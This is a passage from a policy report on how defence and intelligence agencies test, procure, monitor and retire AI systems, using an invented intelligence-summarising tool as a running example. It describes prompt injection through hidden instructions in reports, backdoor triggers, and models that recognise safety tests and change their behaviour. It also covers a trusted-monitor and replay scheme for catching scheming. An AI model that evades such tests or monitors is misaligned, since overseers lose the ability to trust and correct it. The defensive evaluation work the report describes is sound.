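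An alternative to banning Chinese models is to judge every model by the same test. An article in Just Security proposes a common standard covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary, and would treat any model that met it as safe. It argues that no Chinese model would currently come close. NIST could issue such a standard but could not make it binding. The main advantage of a common standard is that it would also catch a poorly defended American model, which a ban would let through.

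Testers can measure how a model responds to the backdoor triggers they try, but not whether it has others, so the proposal is too optimistic in listing backdoors among the things testers can measure. A supplier that knows the standard can also train a model to pass. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found several Chinese models that recognise safety tests and change their behaviour; American models also recognise tests.

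Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that developers could train the censorship out of Chinese models and label products built on them. Retraining might work for censorship, because testers can check whether the censorship is gone. But engineers cannot confirm that retraining has removed a hidden trigger if they do not know about it. Retraining also does not address dependence on Chinese models, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues would give China leverage even if nobody there interfered with the models.

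For sensitive defence and intelligence work, agencies have strong reasons to exclude suppliers that a hostile government can compel. A hidden trigger in a model could do great harm, testing cannot rule one out, and other suppliers offer good alternatives. Agencies should still test every remaining model to the same standard, because an attacker can poison public data that an American developer collects, or break into a British supplier.

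Agencies also need to know which models they are using. The chairs cite Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, as one firm that uses Chinese models, and an agency could buy such a product without realising that it contains one. The chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components. Section 1532 covers successors to DeepSeek's own models, but it is unclear whether it covers models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's. Britain would have to define its rule differently, since most of the leading models its agencies might buy are foreign. It would need to decide which governments it does not trust, and how much control by one of them would rule a supplier out.

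## How should test findings decide what is bought?

An agency should decide before testing what results a system must achieve, reject any product that falls short, and compare the rest on price and convenience. Otherwise a good average score can hide a dangerous weakness. The contract should also secure the access and information that later tests need, because a supplier has little reason to offer them once it has made the sale.

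### From requirement to contract

Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical military purchase into six phases. They wrote the study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and it covers AI for military operations, including intelligence. The coastline team could use evidence in every phase:

| Phase | How the team uses evidence |
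|---|---|
| Assess the need | Measure how long analysts take without the tool, and how often they make severe errors |
| Write technical requirements | Turn the need into results that a test can check |
| Invite offers | Publish a few sample bundles and ask suppliers for their own test results |
| Evaluate and select | Test the products on bundles that no supplier has seen |
| Sign and manage the contract | Write the required results into the contract and test what the supplier delivers |
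| Review | Compare results in service with the original tests |

Although these phases often overlap or repeat with AI, Goussac and Boulanin want militaries to write "explicit, testable and contractable" requirements before they invite offers. A requirement that summaries be trustworthy is not something a tester can measure. A better requirement would be that the tool make severe errors in fewer than 3% of bundles, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that figure.

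### The system card

The officials who approve a purchase need to see all this evidence together. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, proposed collecting it in a system card, and the full CETaS report sets out a template with six parts. Here is a shortened card for the coastline tool, with invented entries:

| Part of the card | What it records | Entry for the coastline tool |
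|---|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, people responsible, main concerns | Condenses about 20 public reports into a page; red warning for security |
| Mission and legal compliance | Users, banned uses, legal basis, alternatives without AI | Ten analysts, every morning; no forwarding of summaries as finished intelligence; the work takes 40 minutes by hand |
| Supply chain | Who did what; origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models | A British firm built the product on an American model, whose developer will not disclose the training data |
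| Performance and security | Test results, reasons for choosing the measures, red-team reports | Severe errors in 3 of 300 bundles; obeyed 6 of 200 hidden instructions |
| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | Changing a person's name altered the summary of 1 report in 100 |
| Updating | Staff training, error reporting, dates of updates and reviews | 30 days' notice of a new model; next review in six months |

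The agency completes the mission and legal part without the supplier. It must explain why the tool is better than the options without AI, so reviewers may conclude that the agency should buy nothing. Legal compliance is separate from ethics because a lawful use can still be wrong. The agency and supplier should work together on the supply chain, ideally with at least one supplier employee who has security clearance.

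The performance part should include *precision* (the share of alerts that are correct) and *recall* (the share of real cases found), which suit screening tools. The coastline team would report severe errors instead and explain why. CETaS expects agencies to run their own tests in most cases, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce an agency's operating conditions.

People can easily fill such a card with opinions, which one government interviewee complained about in existing model cards. The claim "our tool resists hidden instructions" gives a reviewer no evidence to examine unless it comes with test results, such as the outcomes of 200 attempts to make the tool follow such instructions, with the date and product version.

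### Who judges the card, and what if a supplier withholds information?

Under the CETaS proposal, some people fill in the card and others judge it. Interviewees thought that reviewers needed technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and one suggested that a board with a mix of expertise advise the senior official responsible. They also warned that such experts were scarce, and boards may be reluctant to take responsibility for a system that no single member fully understands.

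The coastline tool made 3 errors in 300 bundles, which just meets the 3% limit because the upper end of the confidence interval is 2.9%. The hidden instructions are a bigger problem, because if the tool follows 3% of them, an opponent who plants 20 has about a 46% chance that at least one works. The reviewers should send the product back, then test the new version with different instructions, since the supplier may have fixed only how the tool responds to the old ones.

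The missing information about training data is harder to deal with. An agency can make disclosure a condition of the contract, or look for other evidence through site visits, questionnaires and checks on the supplier's other customers. If the supplier still refuses, the agency must fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. CETaS acknowledges that its method depends on suppliers who may not want to share everything.

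The report leaves open whether a refusal to reveal training data should be a red flag. The answer should depend on how the system will be used. Reviewers might accept undisclosed training data in a summariser that reads only public reports and cannot send messages, but they should probably reject a targeting tool on those grounds, because a hidden flaw could get people killed.

The template contains no pass marks or test methods. CETaS considered giving every system the same series of tests, which would make products easy to compare but would suit some uses badly. It also considered letting buyers choose from a wide range of methods, which is more flexible but can confuse them. As a compromise, it recommended a short list of methods approved for national security, advice on choosing between them, and completed cards as examples. It left that guidance for others to write, and it is unclear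 whether anyone has.

### The AI Model Arena

In November 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a platform that can test up to 100 models side by side. The Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The platform builds on a Royal Navy project in which the ministry first ran its own side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers.

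Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, describes the process for Advai. The company and a defence customer design tests for a particular use, such as detecting objects or retrieving information. Suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, every model takes the same tests, and the results appear on live leaderboards. The Arena assesses four qualities:

- *performance*, or how well the model does the task
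- *reliability*, or how consistently it behaves in normal conditions
- *robustness*, or how consistently it behaves in unusual conditions
- *security*, or how consistently it behaves under attack

The Arena went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In September, the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited suppliers to compete with models that detect military objects for swarms of autonomous drones. The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. Suppliers who got through would work with military users on more realistic data from 14 to 30 October, and a third stage would follow in early 2027. It is unclear how many suppliers took part or how their models scored.

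Judging suppliers by what their models do is clearly better than judging them by proposals and demonstrations, and it gives small companies a fairer chance against famous ones. But the timetable left only three days between the first two stages, which is little time to work out why each model failed. The competition also tests image recognition, which software can score automatically. It is unclear whether the Arena has tested a tool that summarises intelligence.

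### Can a quick ranking mislead a buyer?

Suppose 100 models each label 80% of images correctly, and the Arena tests them on 200 images. If the models make their mistakes independently, the top model will score about 87% by luck. A buyer who expects 87% in service will get about 80%.

Suppose that one of the 100 models is really better, at 84%. It would finish first only about one time in six. If the ten highest-scoring models went on to the next stage, it would have a little over a 50% chance of being among them. On a test of 2,000 images, it would finish first more than 95% of the time. Luck would matter somewhat less in a real test, because models tend to get the same images wrong.

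A large test is practical for images, but written summaries usually need expert scoring. An expert who spends 20 minutes on each summary would need about 670 hours to score 2,000 from a single product. A quick ranking of summarising tools will therefore probably be based on few cases, and the buyer should test the leading products again on new cases.

Combining the four qualities into one score causes a different problem. Here are two invented models:

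| | Performance | Reliability | Robustness | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 92 | 90 | 88 | 60 | 82.5 |
| Model Q | 84 | 83 | 82 | 78 | 81.75 |

Model P has the higher average, but an agency that expects attacks should prefer Model Q. Setting a minimum score for each quality avoids the mistake of choosing by the average alone.

Feedback can also distort the ranking. The Ministry of Defence wants suppliers to use their results to improve their models, so the Arena should keep some cases back for a final round.

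Finally, the Arena ranks models, so the buyer still has to test the complete product.

The ministry describes the Arena as a way to sort candidates before fuller testing, which is a sensible use of a quick ranking. Its claim that the Arena will "ultimately deliver the same insight" as more intensive reviews is much less plausible. Fawcett reports that the platform can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and at lower cost. These figures come from the company that built the platform and do not show whether it picks the right models. The ministry could check this by putting a few low-ranked models through full testing alongside the leaders. If some of them did as well as the leaders, the Arena would be rejecting good products.

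### Fast purchases and too few expert buyers

Britain's three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI makes quick rankings attractive. In a CSIS brief on British defence procurement, Di Cooke supports faster buying but argues that the Ministry of Defence has too few people who can judge what it buys. Cooke cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry, which found that AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions. Interviewees made similar complaints to CETaS in 2023.

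The ministry has begun to train some of its commercial staff, including with a course called "How to buy AI". CSIS wants it to go further:

- Teach every procurement officer the basics of AI, and give specialist training to those who handle riskier purchases.
- Bring in experts from universities and industry for fixed periods.
- Make the Arena permanent, with its own funding and secure facilities for classified tests.
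- Agree on common terms for describing AI systems, including how much authority each one has.
- Publish the minimum evidence that a system needs at each of JSP 936's five risk levels.

Basic AI training matters for procurement officers because suppliers increasingly build AI into products they sell for other purposes. An officer buying logistics software might not realise that it contains a language model. A published minimum standard of evidence would probably help most in a three-month purchase, because the team would not have to invent its own.

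CSIS proposes a supporting role for AISI, which would contribute to the training and advise on how to classify AI capabilities. The Defence AI Centre would continue to run the Arena. Powell and Oswald had earlier suggested that AISI help national security departments with assurance. AISI would not approve purchases under either proposal.

Goussac and Boulanin found the same pressure for speed in Ukraine, the United States and Britain. Ukrainian military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, run by the state programme Brave1. The US Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In 2024, Britain set a limit of three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. All three countries have made commitments on responsible AI, but public documents contain little detail on how officials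 carry out the necessary checks at this speed.

Both studies recommend that governments tell suppliers what evidence they expect. Goussac and Boulanin include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols in this. They also argue that a military's legal obligations and policy commitments require it to keep its own capacity to test suppliers' claims. They want states to discuss procurement internationally, because each is now working through the same problems alone. The CSIS brief is more practical for a British official because it names a body to carry out each step.

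Neither study shows that slower purchases produce better systems. Delay also has drawbacks in a war, because an opponent can find a way to counter a new AI system within months. A quick purchase with narrow operating limits and a right to cancel may be safer than a slow one that relies on two-year-old tests. The agency still has to run the tests that could rule a product out.

Industrial policy can also conflict with test results. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the government directed departments to prioritise British suppliers of AI. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies. An agency may have good reasons to choose a slightly weaker British product, such as less exposure to foreign export controls. It should record how much performance it is giving up,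 and should not lower a safety limit to allow the purchase.

### Contract terms that make testing possible

A lawyer in law enforcement told CETaS that "contract is king". The Ministry of Defence's standard terms on intellectual property date from an era of patents, designs and technical documents, and according to CSIS they do not adequately cover training data or model weights. The two reports recommend terms that would help testers in several ways:

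| Term | What the agency should secure | How it helps testers |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | The right to audit and spot-check the system, or to have an independent tester do it | They can repeat tests and investigate failures |
| Notice of changes | A minimum period before the supplier changes or withdraws the service | They can test the new version before staff rely on it |
| Data rights | Control over test questions, logs and any model adapted with the agency's data | They can keep tests secret and reuse them with another supplier |
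| Disclosure of components | A list of the models and other parts inside the product, and the countries where it runs | They can spot banned models and hidden changes |
| Saved versions | A dated copy of the system if it causes harm | They can reproduce the failure |

The notice period should be long enough for a full test. If experts need 20 minutes to score each of 300 bundles, the work takes 100 hours, or about a week and a half for two people. Thirty days' notice would be plenty, but only if the supplier provides the new version at the start of that period.

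CSIS also recommends *escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds the model's weights and training data in case the supplier fails or refuses access. A small company that depends on defence contracts might agree, but a large American developer is unlikely to hand over its most valuable model for one British contract, and the ministry would need expensive hardware to run it. For such models, it would be more realistic to require the supplier to keep the tested version available for some months after releasing a new one.

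British officials can start from model terms instead of writing every clause from scratch. CETaS points to examples from the City of Amsterdam and the European Union, although lawyers would have to adapt them to the law of England and Wales.

### When the supplier limits use

A supplier may forbid some of the uses an agency has in mind. Hogan Lovells gives the example of Raven Assist, a fictional tool that helps analysts sort sensor data. Its supplier bans using it to select or guide lethal force, and can suspend the service if the customer does so. At first, analysts use the tool away from live operations. Then a contractor connects it to another system, and the tool's output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone.

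The customer argues that a person made the decision. The supplier replies that it wanted to keep its tool well away from lethal decisions, whoever makes them. Both are reasonable readings of "no lethal targeting", so Hogan Lovells recommends backing important limits with technical controls, such as permissions, activity logs and a process for approving new uses.

Testers can also check technical controls. For example, they could try to send Raven Assist's output to the drone system to see whether the block works. They should also switch the tool off without warning during an exercise to find out whether analysts could cope if the supplier suspended it. Testing before purchase cannot reveal every later use, because staff and contractors may connect the tool to systems that nobody considered.

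A dispute of this kind between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) became public in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the surveillance would threaten civil liberties and that current models were too unreliable for the weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Tests could help show whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, but they cannot settle whether a company or a government should set the limits on surveillance.

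Before an agency spends money on tests, it should get the supplier to say in writing whether it will allow each planned use. Procurement law often restricts changes to a contract after the award, so the agency should also ask about uses likely to come up later. If the supplier refuses to allow a use the agency needs, the product is unsuitable however well it scores. If the agency might need that use but isn't certain to, it could still buy the product and keep a tested alternative from another supplier.

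## When should a system enter service, and when must it be tested again?

A system should enter service once it has met limits the agency set before testing, and once a named official has accepted the remaining risk. It should begin with low-stakes work and gain wider permissions as evidence builds. The agency should test it again when the model, the task or the opponent changes, or when its results in service fall below its original test results by more than chance would explain. Suppliers often update models faster than agencies can approve them, so some of this testing must be automatic.

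### Turning a result into a decision

The coastline team required the whole 95% confidence interval for severe errors to be below 3%, which allows at most three errors in 300 bundles. Suppose a product makes six. Its error rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 4.3%, so it fails. A team that likes the product might argue that the limit was always meant to apply to the measured rate, which is below 3%. That would be a much weaker test. A tool with a true error rate of 4% would pass the original test about one time in 500, but the new one about one time in seven.

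Pistillo and Stix want US agencies to write acceptable failure rates into the test plan before testing starts, along with the number of tests and the time and access testers will have. For scheming, the rates would identify what is clearly intolerable rather than serve as strict cut-offs, because there is not yet enough science to justify a precise figure. They could be zero for warfighting, and would be higher where testers had given the model a conflicting goal and pushed it to misbehave.

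This flexibility is reasonable for artificial scenarios, but it could let a team explain away a bad result. One solution is to define three ranges of results in advance: pass, fail, and a middle range where a senior official must decide and explain the decision in writing.

The cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets out three possible recommendations after testing: proceed, proceed with conditions, or rework. JSP 936, from the UK Ministry of Defence, adds a fourth outcome by accepting that AI is sometimes too hard to assure for the risk involved, in which case teams must not adopt it.

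| Outcome | When it is appropriate | Example for the coastline tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets every limit for all the planned work | It passes in English and Russian |
| Approve with limits | It meets them for only part of the work | It passes in English but not Russian, so analysts may use it only for English reports |
| Return for more work | It has a fault that the supplier can probably fix | It obeys hidden instructions in 6 of 200 reports |
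| Reject | Nobody can fix the fault or obtain the necessary evidence, or the system is no better than current practice | Analysts with the tool make more severe errors than analysts without it |

Someone must then accept the remaining risk. When a system moves from development to operational use, JSP 936 requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer of the receiving organisation to understand and accept the risk of using it. But the Army has only one such officer, who cannot know every system well. Acceptance would probably mean more if it also came from the manager whose decisions depend on the system. That manager should sign a statement of what may go wrong and how often, such as "I accept that this system may produce up to seven seriously misleading pages a year".

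### Entering service in stages

*Developmental testing* takes place in controlled conditions while engineers are building or adapting a system. In *operational testing*, the intended users try the system under realistic conditions. Pistillo and Stix propose that a model move to operational testing only if it appears reliable and controllable in developmental testing. It would then start with unclassified information, few permissions and work such as document automation, where a mistake does little harm. The agency would repeat the tests as it gradually moved the model to higher-stakes uses.

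The coastline tool might go through these stages:

1. Testers run it on old reports, on a network with no outside connection.
2. Analysts use it for a weekly digest of public news, and still read every report themselves.
3. Analysts use its daily page to decide which public reports to read in full.
4. The agency lets it search a small internal archive, after new security tests.

Each stage should last for a set number of cases, because a quiet month provides little evidence. One team would need more than a year to produce 300 pages. Several teams could therefore share the work, or the agency could accept weaker evidence for a step it can easily reverse.

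Pistillo and Stix also explain what to do if worrying behaviour appears during operational testing. A weaker but more trusted model monitors the outputs and flags anything suspicious. Testers then save the main model's full context, stop the real task, and return to controlled conditions, where they run thousands of simulations from the same point to see what the model might have done next. A single odd event is hard to interpret, but thousands of replays can show whether it was a fluke. The method depends on the monitor flagging the event and on the main model not detecting that the replay is a test.

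Starting a system on low-stakes work limits the harm it can do, but also limits what evaluators can learn about it. A model that formats documents has little reason or opportunity to misuse a password, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about how it would act with access to secret files. Pistillo and Stix therefore suggest planting temptations in realistic settings, but acknowledge that such tests are hard to build and need constant updating. The agency should repeat its tests for overreach each time it grants a new permission.

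The Pentagon has partly followed this approach with GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT launched with chat, files and a few other features, and officials planned to add more over time.

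The number of users grew much faster. The department planned the platform for more than three million people, and over two million used it in a single week, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. If each of them asked one question and one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error (a hypothetical rate), there would be 2,000 serious errors a week. At that scale, a problem missed in a 500-person trial could affect many decisions before anyone reported it.

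### Monitoring a system in service

Staff complaints are a poor measure of a system's accuracy, because analysts rarely notice omissions. Experts should therefore monitor accuracy by checking a random sample of outputs against the source reports. They should use the same scoring rules as in the original test, because stricter scoring could look like a decline in the system's accuracy.

JSP 936 also requires staff to monitor whether the system still works within its operating limits. For the coastline tool, that could mean tracking the length, language and source of incoming reports. If half of them start coming from a video site, the original test results may no longer apply, even though the tool has not changed. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, the directive requires an expert to do additional checks on its output.

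The agency should log the system's version, the reports it read, the page it produced and any corrections by analysts. The agency can then trace an error to its cause and find other pages with the same fault. The cross-government framework suggests recording each incident and how long staff took to detect and resolve it. If staff rarely override the system, that could mean that it works well or that nobody is checking its output.

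CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service. It wants AI Model Arena results to serve as the baseline for later monitoring, but says there is no defined route for this yet. It also wants contracts to reserve money for monitoring, evaluation and retraining, because unfunded monitoring tends to depend on goodwill.

### How large a fall in accuracy should trigger a re-test?

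This example of a rule for the coastline tool uses invented numbers. Twelve teams now use the tool and produce about 250 pages a month. In the original test, experts judged 270 of 300 pages (90%) acceptable and found severe errors in three. Each month, the experts score 100 randomly chosen pages, which takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes a page.

- If 17 or more of the 100 pages are unacceptable, the agency repeats the full test.
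- If 42 or more of the last 300 pages are unacceptable, it also repeats the full test.
- If four or more of the 100 pages contain a severe error, the teams stop using the tool while reviewers investigate.

If the tool is still 90% accurate, the first limit has about a 2% chance of triggering a re-test in any month, or about 22% over a year. If accuracy falls to 80%, the limit has an 81% chance of detecting the fall in the first month and a 96% chance within two months. If accuracy falls only to 85%, the chance of detecting it is about one in three each month. The second limit is for this kind of slow decline, and has about a 70% chance of detecting it once the tool has been at 85% for three months.

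The third limit would also stop an unchanged tool in about 2% of months. It would stop the tool in about 74% of months if the severe error rate rose from 1% to 5%. Stricter limits would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms, which staff might learn to ignore.

The 90% baseline is uncertain, because a system that scored 270 out of 300 could have a true rate of 87%. The first limit would then trigger a re-test about one month in seven, even though nothing had changed. A larger original test would reduce this problem.

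A single team that collects about 21 pages a month would need almost five months to reach 100. It could instead run the same set of old bundles through the tool every month. This would show whether the tool had changed, but not whether the reports had become harder, so the team would also have to watch for changes in the material.

### What else should trigger a re-test?

Some changes should trigger a re-test before any fall in accuracy appears:

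| Trigger | Example for the coastline tool | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the same interface | Severe errors, hidden instructions, and a short trial with analysts |
| New tools or data | The tool can now search an internal archive | Access controls and attempts to extract files |
| New task | Another team wants to use it to estimate fuel supplies | Everything that depends on the task, because an omitted tanker is now a severe error |
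| Changed adversary | A hostile navy starts planting text on shipping websites | New attacks by a red team |
| Incident | A false claim leads to a wasted request for satellite images | The same case, then many similar ones |

Under JSP 936, teams must also show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the host system, such as new processors or a new operating system.

CSIS recommends that contracts specify in advance what will trigger a decision on retraining a model and who will make it. Triggers would include signs of declining performance, incident reports, changes in the operating environment and new defence policy. The Responsible AI Senior Officer would decide routine cases and pass major ones up the approval chain. CSIS argues that leaving the timing to case-by-case judgement risks delay. The same approach would work for re-testing, where a project team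 may be reluctant to reopen a decision it worked hard to get.

### Fast updates and slow approval

If a supplier releases a new version every month and the agency takes three months to approve each one, analysts will always be about three versions behind. Their version may also have security flaws that the supplier has already fixed. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The testing may have been worthwhile, but a supplier could release a newer model during an eight-week delay.

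CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that defence AI needs updates too often for full approval each time. It proposes faster approval for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same kind of work. Changes to the model's architecture, its area of use or its risks would still need full approval.

This distinction works well for a model that an agency adapts itself. It is harder to apply to a rented language model, because the agency cannot see what the supplier changed. An update that the supplier calls minor could still alter how the model handles Russian place names. The agency should therefore run the same automated tests on every update, and choose the route using both the results and the supplier's description.

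Automated re-testing makes approval much faster, but an unchanged pass rate can hide new failures. The cross-government framework gives the example of a team that re-runs its whole test suite after each monthly update and gets a 98% pass rate. Suppose the old and new versions of a tool both pass 294 of 300 cases but fail on different ones. Analysts who have learned the old version's weaknesses will now check the wrong things. The report on an update should therefore list the cases that the old version passed and the new one failed.

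Automated tests also cannot show whether people check a more fluent version less carefully, and reusing the same questions makes those questions more likely to leak. For a tool like the coastline tool, the agency could run the new version beside the old one for two weeks and show analysts only the old version's pages. Experts would then examine the pages that differ most. The agency should also repeat the planted-error experiment about once a year.

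Using several suppliers makes approval slower still. An agency with three models that each change monthly has 36 updates a year to test. It could keep one model in service and test the reserve models less often, as long as it tests a reserve fully before relying on it.

### Using a system before the evidence is complete

Defenders of fast deployment argue that waiting is risky too. When ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, a US official said the department was moving at "wartime speed" to deploy new abilities faster than its opponents could adapt.

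The argument is strongest where the alternative is very poor. Suppose a unit evacuating civilians receives 2,000 messages a day in a language that only two of its staff can read, and they have time to read only 100. If they pick messages at random, they will find about 5% of the warnings. A translation tool that finds 70% would be a great improvement, even if nobody had tested it properly. (These figures are invented.) JSP 936 allows teams to compare risks in a similar way.

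The argument is weaker for a tool that selects targets, because an error could kill someone and nobody can reverse that. It is also weak when the only reason to rush is fear of falling behind.

The British directive accepts that a fast-changing operation may involve considerable uncertainty, and that ethical risks may need to be balanced against military needs. But risk owners must understand the uncertainty and explain it to everyone involved. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must make sure somebody identifies and manages the risks of the trade-off. CSIS wants evidence proportionate to the risk at every step of a fast-track contract.

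An agency could add stricter conditions of its own, such as limiting the tool to one task, having a person check any output that would lead to an irreversible act, and logging everything for later review. It should also run a short test first. Scoring thirty cases at 20 minutes each takes about ten hours, and a result with no failures supports a claim that the tool fails less than 10% of the time. Because an emergency exception can easily become permanent, the approval should expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless an official renews it with new evidence.

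### Taking a system out of service

British police forces suspended some uses of AI in 2026 after starting them too early. Alex Murray, the head of the national centre PoliceAI (Science and Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026), told forces in England and Wales to pause certain uses of generative AI in criminal justice, including the preparation of court statements. Several forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them (IBTimes UK, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, 2026). Murray said that all forces had a policy of checking everything Copilot produced, but West Midlands Police had still passed on a football match that Copilot invented.

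Stopping a tool does not remove its earlier output from case files. A Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce case paperwork intended to influence charging decisions, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). Several rape convictions are under review. Nobody has brought charges, and the allegation concerns deliberate misuse more than a faulty tool. But any force in this position has to find every document the AI affected. JSP 936 would make this easier in defence, because it requires clear labels on documents and images that AI helped to produce.

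The largest documented withdrawal followed a contract dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic and was unrelated to test results. In early 2026, the department declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. About 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by 10 September, according to Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A district judge ruled in August that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless", but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Michael said the department had used two different laws, which led to separate cases.

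Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The switch took more than six months even with strong political pressure to make it, so an agency that finds a dangerous fault in a deeply embedded model could not expect to replace it in a week. Michael also said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster. These are impressions, and it is unclear whether the department repeated its fitness tests on the replacements.

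An agency should therefore plan for withdrawal before a system enters service. It needs to know who can switch the system off, what staff will use instead, and what will happen to the stored data. The cross-government framework also warns that people can lose the skills they would need if the AI failed. Working without the tool one morning a month would keep the coastline team's analysts in practice and show whether they can still do the work by hand in 40 minutes.

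## Who should run the tests, and who should see the results?

The agency that will use a system should run the final tests, because it has the secret data, the analysts and the legal responsibility. A central evaluation body such as AISI should supply methods, train the agency's testers and join them for the riskiest systems. Agencies can publish how they test, but should usually keep the test questions secret and show detailed results only to people with security clearance, including some with no stake in the purchase. The United States made more of its AI testing secret in 2026, although its new secret tests measure how well models can hack, not whether they are fit for government work.

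### Four possible testers

The coastline team could test its summarising tool itself or ask AISI to do it. It could also hire an accredited private firm, meaning one that an official body has approved as competent, or let the supplier run the tests and have an official check the results.

| Who tests | Independence | Access to secret data | Skill | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Weak if the project team judges its own choice | Full | Knows the work, but may lack statisticians and red-teamers | Fast with trained staff | High if every agency writes its own tests |
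| A central evaluation body | Strong towards suppliers, weaker towards ministers | Needs cleared staff and secure networks | Strong on models, weaker on analysts' work | Slow if many agencies are waiting | Shared, but needs permanent staff |
| An accredited firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Cleared staff only | Varies | Fast once staff have clearance | A fee for each test |
| The supplier, with an official check | Weakest | Usually none | Knows the product best | Fastest | Lowest at first |

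Suppliers can fix faults as they find them, but they also gain the most from a good score. The coastline tool passes its main test if it makes severe errors in at most three of 300 bundles. A tool with a true error rate of 3% would pass about one time in 50. If the supplier ran the test on 20 different sets of bundles and reported only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about one in three, even though every number in the report would be accurate.

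An official who checks the results later can miss even false ones. Suppose the supplier marks six of the 300 summaries as sound although they contain severe errors. An official who rescores a random 30 has a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six. Rescoring 100 raises the chance to 91%. The official should therefore choose the bundles, ask for the results of every run and rescore a large sample.

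Agencies have a conflict of interest too, because the manager who asked for the tool may have promised savings. Their testers should report to someone outside the project. Agencies also duplicate work when they test separately. If a bundle and its answer key take four hours to write, a set of 300 takes 1,200 hours, and five agencies writing their own sets need 6,000 hours.

A central body could write the shared parts once. It would also see many products, so it might recognise a fault that a single agency would dismiss as bad luck. But its testers would not know which errors are severe for a particular task unless the team told them.

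A private firm's independence depends largely on who hires it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. A firm has a reason to be lenient if the supplier pays it and can replace it next year. An agency should choose the firm itself and pay it from a budget that the project team does not control.

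Firms can also build tests for officials to use. Scale AI wrote the DualChem chemistry questions under a research agreement with CAISI and ran about 30 leading models on them. The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division of labour would work for fitness tests too, provided the firm doesn't sell one of the products being tested.

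### Britain's market for testing firms

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market. According to techUK's *One year on*, the market added over £1 billion to the economy in 2024. That averages roughly £2 million a company, so many are probably small. A small firm that gets most of its income from one ministry may hesitate to fail a product that the ministry wants.

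Karner and colleagues found that both supply and demand problems limit the market. In defence and security, these problems probably make each other worse. A firm has to pay for clearances and secure premises before it can do the work, and it will pay only if it expects regular contracts. Agencies have little reason to offer those contracts until someone can tell them which firms are competent.

Accreditation could solve this circular problem if it tested what firms can do. An accreditor could give every firm the same product with 20 known faults and count how many each one finds. Laboratories in other fields take similar tests. Finding 18 of the faults would be better evidence of a firm's skill than a well-written procedures manual. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, might be well placed to run such a scheme, since it already leads a new Centre for AI Measurement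 that supports assurance firms.

Powell and Oswald concluded that government lacks the skills and money to build AI without private involvement. But techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* warns that a state that can't identify a system's failures for itself has to rely on the vendor. It describes Britain's testers, including the Defence AI Centre, AISI and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, as fragmented. techUK represents technology companies, some of which would gain from more spending on assurance, but the warning applies equally to a state that hands all its testing to private firms. Agencies need enough in-house skill to judge the quality of a test report.

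### Should AISI test systems itself?

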